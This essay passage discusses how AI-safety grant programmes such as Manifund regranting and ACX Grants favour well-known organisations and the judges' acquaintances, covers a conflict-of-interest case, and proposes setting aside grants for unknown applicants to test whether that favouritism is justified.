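Regrantors also fund organisations that are already well known. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from spring 2025 to mid-2026, worth about $2 million. About three-quarters were for $10,000 or less, but the five best-funded projects received over 40% of the money. They included Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs well-known websites and a conference venue. Grants to such organisations may be excellent, but the field learns little from them about who else is good.

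### Backing people the judges know

All four programmes favour people with some connection to the judges, whether past winners' friends, a blog's readers, former students or course participants. Defenders can reply that the programmes are meant to use personal knowledge. Hubinger knew things about Hoogland that no application form could show, and a rule against funding acquaintances would have wasted that knowledge.

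The reply supports the grants better than it supports the scouting. Suppose 30% of a judge's acquaintances are strong, compared with 10% of strangers. The average acquaintance is then above the bar, so a first grant to one is worth making for the project alone. But the information from that grant is worth only 0.45 units, about half as much as from a stranger, because the funder would have made the larger grant without it.

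Checking a stranger also costs little compared with what it can yield. Ten extra hours at $100 an hour cost $1,000, while the first grant in the worked example is worth a net $37,000 at the bar. But a part-time judge may not have ten hours to spare. Having many judges spreads the work and increases the number of people whom at least one judge knows.

Personal knowledge is least persuasive when the judge has a stake in the result. Dan Hendrycks, a Manifund regrantor who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to a publishing project run by the centre. Richardson considered this a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting, since a donor who wanted to support the centre could have given to it directly. Hendrycks objected to the example, partly because the publication was only weeks old. ACX Grants handled two such conflicts in its 2025 round by bringing in an outside funder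 for projects run by its own evaluators, one of whom was Sempere.

Favouring acquaintances who have no such tie to the judge is harder to police, and banning grants to them would do more harm than good. A programme could instead reserve a fifth of its first grants for people whom none of its judges had heard of. Someone who did not know which grants those were would then assess all the finished work. If the strangers did nearly as well as the others, the judges' networks would be adding little. If they did much worse, the programme would have evidence that favouring people the judges know is justified, which it now has to assume.
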